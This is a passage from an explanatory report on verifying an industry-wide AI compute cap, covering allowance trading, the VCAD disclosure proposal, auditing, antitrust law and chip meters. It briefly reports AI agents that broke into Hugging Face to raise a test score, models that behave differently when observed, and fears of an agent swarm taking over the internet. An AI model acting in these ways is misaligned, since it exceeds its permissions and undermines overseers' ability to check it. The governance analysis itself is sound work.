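The trade helps both labs and leaves the cap unchanged, but a public registry would show this whole table. As soon as the trade went through, the other labs would know that Lab E planned to use a quarter more compute than its quota, and that Lab A did not. Once the labs surrendered their allowances, the registry would also show each lab's exact use. Delaying publication by three years, as the EU does for trades, would protect a lab's current plans, though perhaps not its relationship with investors or a rival government.

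The labs could hide most of this with the Pedersen commitments from the Boston section. The registry would store a commitment to each lab's balance instead of the balance itself. To trade, Labs A and E would jointly produce a commitment to the amount, T = g²h^t, and the registry would update both balances:

$$C_A' = \frac{C_A}{T}, \qquad C_E' = C_E \times T$$

T cancels when anyone multiplies all five balances together, so the trade can't have created any allowances. Range proofs would show that the amount traded was not negative and that Lab A had enough allowances to sell. At the end of the quarter, each lab would prove that its committed use was no more than its balance, instead of surrendering a visible number of allowances. Labs B, C and D would learn that Labs A and E had traded, but not how much. As before, the proofs would not show that the committed figures were true.

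With so few traders, a rich lab could also buy up spare allowances to slow its competitors. In Surat, no plant could hold more than 1.5 times its initial allocation or 3% of the whole cap, whichever was greater. A range proof could enforce such a limit on hidden balances, but Surat's limit would be too loose here. It would let Lab A hold 48 million allowances, which means buying 16 million from the others, more than Lab D's entire allocation.

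### A cap that loosens by itself

A ton of CO₂ traps about as much heat whichever plant emits it, and a ton next year will do about the same. A chip-hour buys more every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

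$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

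$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At that rate, a fixed cap of 100 million chip-hours would allow labs to do what would have taken 600 million a year earlier. After two years, it would allow 36 times the original effective compute. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 17 million after one year and 2.8 million after two. By comparison, the EU is lowering its emissions cap each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline.

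The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, so a fixed cap could allow anywhere from the same effective compute to 2,500 times as much after two years. Two of the Llama generations imply improvements of four- to fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold, and the researchers don't know why. They also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. The trend might not continue under a cap, because researchers need chips to test new ideas.

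A 36-fold increase would also probably have only a modest effect on capability, because capability grows with the logarithm of compute. On the researchers' scale, better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year at constant compute, while the best models have been improving by 0.55 points a year. By this estimate, a fixed cap on training compute would slow progress to a little over half its previous speed. Two years under the cap would improve models about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

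Whether gains in algorithmic efficiency matter depends on the purpose of the cap. Bornstein and Bedi want AI to use less power, so they would welcome a method that gets more from each operation. Parties who want to delay dangerous capabilities would have to shrink the cap as algorithms improved. They could measure algorithmic progress every year and adjust the cap to match, but the labs keep their training methods and compute secret, and each would argue for the estimate that suited it. A schedule fixed in advance seems more workable. If the cap halved every year while efficiency rose sixfold, effective compute would still triple each year. After two years it would reach 9 times its original level, compared with 36 times under a constant cap.

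The parties could instead limit how well a model predicts text, as measured by its pretraining loss, the measure behind the "common limits" mentioned in the first section. Better algorithms would not loosen this limit. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable.

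## Compute disclosures checked by an auditor: the VCAD proposal

A fixed cap on compute restricts AI progress less as algorithms improve, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments on chips. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would slow those improvements because it limits experiments as well as training runs. Lifland warns that a rule covering only training runs would let better algorithms accumulate unused. Progress could then jump when a regulator approved the next run, and in the meantime China could steal the algorithms. But to enforce the share cap, a verifier has to establish what each computing job was for.

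In November 2026, Lifland, Dean and Larsen, all from the research group behind the Plan A scenario, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). Under VCAD, each company would log everything that runs on its chips, publish how it divides its compute among a few purposes, and have an outside auditor verify the figures.

Lifland thinks that nearly every plan to slow AI needs something like VCAD, because a company can use chips the auditor doesn't monitor to break almost any rule. Under a deployment lag, for example, companies would be allowed to use only older models in their own research, and an auditor would have to check that no internal job was running a newer one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean think a compute cap on capabilities research is about as good as a lag, or slightly better.

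### From the log to the disclosure

Dean and Larsen start with a database of all the compute a company uses. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user responsible. An entry for a research job also lists its code and datasets. An entry for serving customers lists the model, the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and whether any of the traffic feeds into training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. An auditor could count the tokens in conversations covered by such an agreement but couldn't read the text later.

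Some entries also point to others. If an AI agent launches a training job, for example, their entries point to each other. An auditor needs to see this connection because the agent may use few chip-hours itself while the job uses thousands. The pointers should also make omissions a little harder, since a company that deleted a job's entry would also have to delete every reference to it.

The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. If an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100-hour, 9 million Trainium2 hours count as 6 million. At a rate of 0.6 they would count as 5.4 million, so a company could shrink its total by choosing a lower rate. Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its rates. A shared cap should use the same rates for everyone.

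Next, the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to label each job as capabilities research or not. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Idle time is hard to audit because there is no job to examine. If the five labs' 95 million chip-hours were 93% of what their chips could supply, the idle chips could have supplied another 7 million, which is more than the 5 million of headroom under the cap. An auditor would therefore need independent evidence, such as power readings, that the chips reported as idle were idle.

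Finally, the company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would need to see much more than the public does:

| Step | What the public and rivals see | What an auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Log every job | Nothing | The entries, with code and data for the jobs it selects |
| Convert chip types | The conversion rates | The hours on each type of chip |
| Classify jobs | Descriptions of about 30 projects | The label on every job and the reasons for it |
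| Estimate idle time | The idle share | Evidence that the chips were idle |
| Publish | The shares, the methods, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate | The chip-hours behind each share |

Frequent disclosures make the random sample of projects, introduced in the first section, much more useful. Suppose 1% of the compute that a company labels as something other than capabilities research is mislabeled. One sample of 30 projects would have a 26% chance of including a mislabeled one, but six disclosures in a quarter would cover 180 projects and raise the chance to 84%. But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader might not recognize a mislabeled project.

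Even the shares can reveal information about a lab. Its idle share may jump when it opens a data center, and its capabilities share may jump when it starts a large training run. Rivals could also multiply the shares by outside estimates of the lab's total compute, such as Epoch AI's, to estimate the chip-hours used for each purpose. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, so the parties could let each lab disclose its shares only to its auditor.

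Shares alone are also not enough to check a joint limit on capabilities research. Suppose Lab A spends 10% of its 30 million chip-hours on capabilities research, and Lab E spends 40% of its 8 million. The average of the two shares is 25%, but together the labs spend 6.2 million out of 38 million, or about 16%. The verifier needs each lab's chip-hours, or at least commitments to them.

### Moving compute from research to customers

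Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers (other traffic) | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
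| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The 2% must be separate from the 19% for serving customers, although the caption presents it as part of that share. The other five shares add up to 98%, so the total reaches 100% only if the 2% is counted separately. Adding the 2% to the 64% also gives the 66% reported for capabilities research in a summary of the example. In the second version, the five shares add up to 99%, and the remaining 1% brings the capabilities total to the stated 20%.

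Under this allocation, Lab A would cut capabilities research from 19.8 million chip-hours to 6 million. The freed compute would go to the other active uses in proportion to their original size, with most of it going to customers. Each of these uses would grow about 2.7-fold. The company could earn more revenue in the short run, though its models would improve more slowly.

The authors' main estimate assumes a tighter limit than this example, a 15% cap starting in January 2027. Under that cap, Lab A would have 4.5 million chip-hours for capabilities research instead of 6 million. The authors roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress accelerates sharply. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set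 up a more durable system, such as Plan A.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where a lab should get extra compute for safety research, which can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it delays improvements in customer services. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they suggest that a verifier should check whether compute labeled as safety research is actually used for it, not only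 whether the capabilities share has fallen.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen define capabilities research broadly. Compute counts if its use has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI to help with these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as a company can't make large gains in capability with the compute that falls outside it.

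Westover and Sheffield would also rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, though they would not worry about activities that use very little compute. They say the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety research and for serving customers, which spreads power and information about what models can do. They suggest dropping the exemptions for "narrow safety activities" or "narrow product development" if auditors struggle to apply the narrower definition.

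Some jobs are hard to classify even with a broad definition. Suppose one team builds a test that detects when a model deceives its users. This is safety research until another team uses it to choose training data for a more capable model. Similarly, an engineer might halve the computing needed to answer a customer's question. That improves a product, but the same method could let the lab run twice as many AI research agents on the same chips. The label on a job depends partly on what the company does with the results, which may not be clear until months after the disclosure.

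Counting every doubtful job as capabilities research protects the cap but can discourage useful work. Safety researchers who need to train a model with the latest methods would have to compete with the people building the next product for the same 15%. A lab might then favor safety projects that have little to do with its best models, because those are easier to exempt.

Safety research can also advance capabilities substantially. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues consider a company that uses 70% of its compute for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities research. They assume that the safety research advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capabilities research would, which doubles the effective amount of capabilities research. Gan finds that committing to fixed compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research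 works has little downside unless safety research also advances capabilities. However, Lifland and colleagues expect most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work.

Lifland and colleagues also expect regulators to have trouble telling safety research from work that improves a company's models, because a company knows much more about its research than any regulator does. They suggest requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they claim for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Regulators would check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging the work's purpose. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which could make the experiments less relevant. Lifland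 and colleagues would start with a requirement of perhaps 5% of compute and raise it if the results were good.

Customer traffic raises a similar problem, because a company can train on the conversations it serves. Dean and Larsen would count such traffic toward capabilities. Lifland and colleagues would instead have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. A ban is simpler to state. An auditor would have to inspect training data to enforce either rule, but under the counting rule the auditor would also have to trace the data back to the chip-hours that produced it.

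A narrower rule might avoid some of these disputes. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and moving resources away from them only after they pass a threshold. An auditor would then have fewer activities to identify, but would also have to decide whether a company had crossed the threshold.

Under VCAD, the company classifies its jobs and the auditor reviews the labels. The disclosure would list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. That may be enough for a voluntary report, but a binding cap needs a final decision on each disputed job. The agreement could count a job as capabilities research unless the auditor accepts an exemption, much as the European arms treaty counted every weapon of the listed types unless an exception applied.

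### What an error of 6% would mean

A cap that hurts companies will give them a strong incentive to cheat, and Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown under that pressure. Companies could mislabel jobs or use compute that never enters the log, including compute at other companies. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could still limit the error to about 6%, but they do not specify in their summary of this estimate what the 6% is a share of, which is an important omission.

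Suppose Lab A has 30 million chip-hours and reports using exactly 15% of them, or 4.5 million, for capabilities research. If the error is 6% of all its compute, the lab could be hiding another 1.8 million. Its real share would be 21%, and it would be doing 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. If the error is only 6% of the reported capabilities research, the lab could be hiding 0.27 million, and its real share would be 15.9%.

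For a cap on total compute, wrong labels don't matter, because they move chip-hours between categories without changing the sum. Missing or understated jobs do matter. The five labs declare 95 million chip-hours. If each lab's real use were 6% higher than its declared use, the real total would be

$$95 \times 1.06 = 100.7$$

The labs would have broken the cap even though every declaration was within the margin of error. Their 5 million of headroom covers an error of at most 5.3%. To allow for 6%, the agreement could limit declared use to 100 million/1.06, or about 94.3 million, and the labs would then have to cut their declared use slightly.

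Honest mistakes would do less damage because they partly cancel out. If each lab's figure were typically off by 6%, independently and in a random direction, the total would typically be off by

$$0.06 \times \sqrt{30^2 + 25^2 + 20^2 + 12^2 + 8^2} \approx 2.8$$

million chip-hours. Deliberate errors all go the same way, so an auditor should look at their direction as well as their size. If 18 out of 20 small discrepancies lower a lab's figure, the auditor should be suspicious, because chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about once in 5,000 audits.

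Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal risk. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, then move them to financial filings or another channel with real penalties. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide things from their own leadership. A company could also game the figures without saying anything explicitly false. To prevent such gaming, they would have each company state outright that it is not doing certain things, such as running capabilities research on another company's chips. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully, for fear of signing something false.

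### The auditor as a trusted third party

Anthropic has adopted a broader form of outside oversight. It planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements that include the company's compute allocation. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. He also wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. The next section covers this and other political plans.

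An embedded evaluator who talks to researchers every day might hear about a large project that doesn't appear in the log, which an auditor of records would miss. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors primarily need access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. But he also worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

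An auditor who only checks compute could keep more distance, for example by sending a different team each quarter. But someone still has to understand the research well enough to classify it. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and there may not be enough such people.

Checking compute avoids one difficulty of testing models. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, which found that AI models behave slightly differently depending on who the user seems to be. The number of hours a chip ran is the same whoever checks it. The AI classifiers that label the jobs might still behave differently under observation, so the auditor should run its own classifiers on a sample of the jobs.

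If all five labs trusted the same auditor, it could add up their figures and announce that the total was under 100 million, without the cryptography used in the Boston wage study. But this auditor would hold the secrets of every major lab, so attackers would have a strong reason to target it. METR reports two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information, but an auditor with the job logs of five labs would be a much more attractive target than METR.

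The labs could reduce this risk by hiring separate auditors. Each auditor would check one lab's log and sign a commitment to that lab's total chip-hours. The labs would then add the committed figures using the secure addition from the Boston section, and the calculation would accept only figures with an auditor's signature. No auditor would learn another lab's total, and a lab could no longer enter whatever number it liked. A lab would still have to persuade its rivals that its auditor was honest and competent, so the rivals should have some say in the choice.

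### What outsiders can conclude from a verdict

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders may have to take on trust. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Readers can't check the most important reasons for this conclusion because of the redactions mentioned in the first section.

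METR had dealt with redactions before. In a 2025 pilot, it reviewed both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, it read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. Readers can then see which claims they have to take on trust, but they still can't check them.

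Anthropic's embedded evaluators have similar terms. According to Krywko, they may publish their findings, but Anthropic can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. It can't remove findings just because they are unfavorable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a genuine trade secret from an embarrassing detail.

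How much a favorable verdict should reassure an outsider depends on how often the auditor would miss a violation. Let p be the outsider's initial probability that a lab is complying, a the chance that the auditor passes a lab that complies, and b the chance that it passes one that doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a lab with a passing verdict is complying is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

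Suppose p is 70% and a is 95%. If the auditor misses 20% of violations, a pass raises the probability of compliance to 92%. If the auditor misses 60%, a pass raises it only to 79%. Several auditors could do better than one, but not by much if they all rely on the same company records.

Readers can't learn b from the verdict, but the parties could estimate it by planting errors. A referee that all the labs accept could add, say, 20 false entries to copies of the logs and count how many the auditors find. If they find 16, they miss roughly 20% of errors of that kind, though a lab determined to cheat might hide its errors better than the referee did.

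A verdict on compliance with a compute cap should need fewer redactions than METR's assessment did. METR was judging how fast research was progressing, and the best evidence for that may be the research itself. An auditor checking a cap could publish the counting rules, the number of jobs sampled, and the size and direction of any discrepancies without describing any experiments. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures, such as the fraction of compute that goes to training, reveal little about whether a hostile state is complying, and proposes a system that would capture evidence about individual workloads instead. VCAD's log contains such detail, but the company writes the log and only the auditor can inspect it.

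Labs could make redacted evidence checkable later. When a lab redacts an audit report, it could publish a hash of the full version, and the auditor could confirm that the two match. A court or a new auditor could then use the hash to check that the report they are given is the original. The lab could also agree to release the redacted passages after, say, two years, when they would be less useful to competitors. This release would come too late to stop a violation, but auditors would have a reason to be careful if they expected others to read the evidence eventually.

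## Rival companies and competition law in the 2026 slowdown plans

A perfect audit would not make it legal for five rival labs to agree on a cap, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they produce. US courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a justification. No company has had to defend an aggregate cap on compute in court, because none of the main slowdown plans of 2026 contains one. But in September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies merely because their leaders had publicly supported slowing down.

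### Four plans in five months

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for tools for a slowdown but set no limit that anyone could check. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that developers might have to pace AI. He was reacting to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to raise their score on a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

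On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was starting to build its own successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. First, each company would take in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step is a kind of shared limit, but it has no number or unit. The evaluators would check compliance, but a team inside one company could not calculate the total across all companies.

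The White House accord of September 29 sets no shared limit. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and put a board committee in charge of all this. The auditor would assess whether a company's own controls work, not how much compute the company uses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in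 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Rivals can usually discuss how to test a model for dangerous behavior without breaking the law. Discussing how many chips each of them will run next quarter would be much riskier, particularly with Nvidia present, since it sells chips to most of them.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and impose "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over building its successors. Auditors and evaluators would presumably check that companies obey the speed limits. The list doesn't include a ceiling on the companies' combined compute, but a statutory limit has a very different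 legal status from one that companies agree among themselves.

### Why an agreed cap may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example of *per se* illegal agreements, and that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. An aggregate cap also looks very much like one.

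Suppose the five labs would otherwise sell 120 million chip-hours of computing a quarter but agree to stop at 100 million. If customers still spend the same amount, the price of a chip-hour rises by 20%. The labs collect the same revenue while running their chips a sixth less, so their profits rise. They may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but a cartel seeking only higher profits could sign the same agreement.

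A cap on training harms customers less directly. They could buy as much computing as before, or even more, but they would wait longer for better models. EU law covers this harm too. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development" as well as production. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, though they had not fixed prices. AI labs would have a better excuse, since they would be holding back a technology to make it safer, but the case shows that a pact to slow development can count as a cartel.

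Article 101 allows an exemption for agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits, the restriction is indispensable, and some competition remains. The labs could probably meet the consumer condition if they proved that a cap would prevent a global catastrophe, because their customers would be among those saved. They might find it harder to show that a private agreement is indispensable, because a government could set the limit instead.

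US courts may not accept a safety argument even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. A lab would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times its customers' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't.

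Verifying a cap also makes it harder for the labs to defend legally. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but also prove that the companies have an agreement. A lab that decides for itself to slow down takes little legal risk, but has little reason to expect rivals to follow. If the five labs sign quotas, publish cryptographic commitments to them and fine Lab E for going over, a plaintiff has little left to prove.

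Felstead also considers a version in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. He finds it more defensible, but one lab's failed safety test could still force another to stop work. Individual quotas would avoid that problem, because one lab's limit would not depend on another's use. Even then, a court could infer an agreement among the labs if each signed only because the others did.

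### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four named plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on September 18, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim the companies coordinated largely on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no published ruling on whether it can go ahead.

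The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). This is probably its main weakness, because US courts require evidence of an agreement, and rivals who act alike or praise the same idea have not necessarily made one. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), but OpenAI could keep that promise whatever its competitors did. A signed cap would be evidence of an agreement, so it would give later plaintiffs a much easier case.

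The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says that it could "kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety. They may both be right, because a lab can hire evaluators or publish its safety tests without anyone's permission, but a shared limit on all the labs is much harder to defend under competition law.

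A waiver from the executive branch would also protect the labs only partly. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away subscribers' right to sue. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act either. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and held that government officials who knew of the scheme could not give the companies immunity by tacitly approving it.

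Most outside experts seem to oppose a broad antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow AI for safety's sake need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the contributors, so this is not a representative poll, but critics of the industry reach a similar conclusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems plausible for work such as sharing test methods, but less so for an aggregate cap, which restricts output by design.

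### Exchanging current data

Rivals can also break the law by exchanging data, even if they never agree on a limit, because competitors who know one another's plans may compete less without discussing it. For example, Lab A can expand to match if it learns that Lab E plans to use 25% more compute next quarter, but it has less reason to expand once it knows that nobody else is doing so.

Sharing data through an intermediary doesn't necessarily solve the competition-law problem. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a US appeals court allowed an employee to sue 14 oil companies that had exchanged salary data through a consultant. The data were current, the companies could see detailed breakdowns, and their staff met to discuss the results. The Boston wage study publishes broad averages instead.

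US regulators used to offer a *safe harbor*, a set of conditions under which they would normally not challenge a survey. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote it for health care in the 1990s, and lawyers in other industries relied on it too. The five labs, which use 30, 25, 20, 12 and 8 million chip-hours, would have failed it:

| Condition | The five labs | Met? |
|---|---|---|
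| An independent party collects the data | An outside auditor would qualify, but servers run by the labs might not | Probably |
| The data are more than three months old | On the day after the quarter ends, the newest data are one day old | Only after a wait |
| At least five companies contribute | Exactly five | Yes |
| No company supplies more than 25% of the total | Lab A supplies 31.6% and Lab B 26.3% | No |

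If the labs waited three months, a breach that began in January might not be discovered until July. The 25% condition is even harder to meet. Lab A's 30 million chip-hours would be a quarter of the total only if the total were 120 million, which is over the cap. The labs could instead bring in smaller companies, but those companies would have to contribute another 25 million chip-hours. The statistics also had to be broad enough to hide each contributor's figures, and labs that collude can subtract their own use from a published total to work out how much the others used.

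A survey that failed the test could still be legal, but regulators might look at the details. The Justice Department withdrew the safe harbor in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials worried that algorithms could extract valuable information even from old data, and that an intermediary might not reduce the harm. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that they have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work. The agencies do not appear to have issued any new guidance yet, so US companies have to rely mainly on court decisions, which usually judge data exchanges under the rule of reason.

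Recent enforcement suggests that a three-month delay would no longer be enough. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Any private data used to train the software would have to be at least 12 months old. The rental market is different from AI, but a compute cap would be nearly useless if it could be checked only with year-old data.

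The European Commission's 2023 guidelines have no comparable safe harbor with fixed numbers. They treat exchanges of information between rivals about current or future production capacity as especially serious, though aggregated figures that hide each company's data are less likely to be a problem. Constantin observes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. They have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The Commission can issue informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts.

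### A limit set by government, or a private total

If Congress set the cap, the labs would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another. Felstead thinks this would remove most of the antitrust problem, although he sees no sign that Congress will act soon. The labs could lobby for the law together, because US law generally protects joint requests to government, even for rules that would restrict competition. A statute like the one Amodei outlined in November would therefore be legally safer than the industry coordination he proposed in September.

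The law would have to impose the limits itself. If it only encouraged the five labs to divide 100 million chip-hours among themselves, their negotiations could again look like a cartel's. A regulator could avoid this by setting quotas with a formula or auctioning allowances. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also help. It gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, and officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But the government would have to determine that there was a threat to national defense. The section is also usually used to increase production, so using it to restrict production would invite a legal challenge.

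With the methods from the Boston section, the labs could privately compute whether their combined use was under 100 million without seeing one another's figures. That may be enough to resolve the separate legal concern about exchanging data, particularly if the only output is a yes or no. Failing the old 25% test would then matter much less, since nobody could use a published total to estimate Lab A's share. The agreement should still forbid the labs from discussing their figures outside the computation.

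Even if each lab's data stays private, the labs are still agreeing to restrict output. In the earlier example, customers lose 20 million chip-hours whether or not the labs can read one another's records. Oil producers could use the same cryptography to enforce a secret production quota, and a court would be unlikely to excuse them because each had kept its sales figures private. The court might even count the cryptography against them, because cartels often collapse when members cheat in secret, and a reliable way to check the total would make cheating harder.

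Combining the two is probably best. A statute would set the cap and require the labs to take part in a private computation. The regulator would receive only the result, and would open a lab's records only if the lab could not prove that it had stayed within its quota. The regulator would then hold far fewer secrets for a foreign government to steal, and the labs would be legally required to enter true figures. The statute could also require the labs to install tamper-resistant meters, so that the figures would not have to come from their own logs.

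## Meters and receipts inside the chip

A lab can take its own chips apart, so a meter inside them has to resist tampering by the lab. Many current designs build on a scheme that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed for catching large secret training runs. Later researchers turned it into designs that could add up all of a lab's chip use, as an aggregate cap requires.

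### Shavit's snapshots

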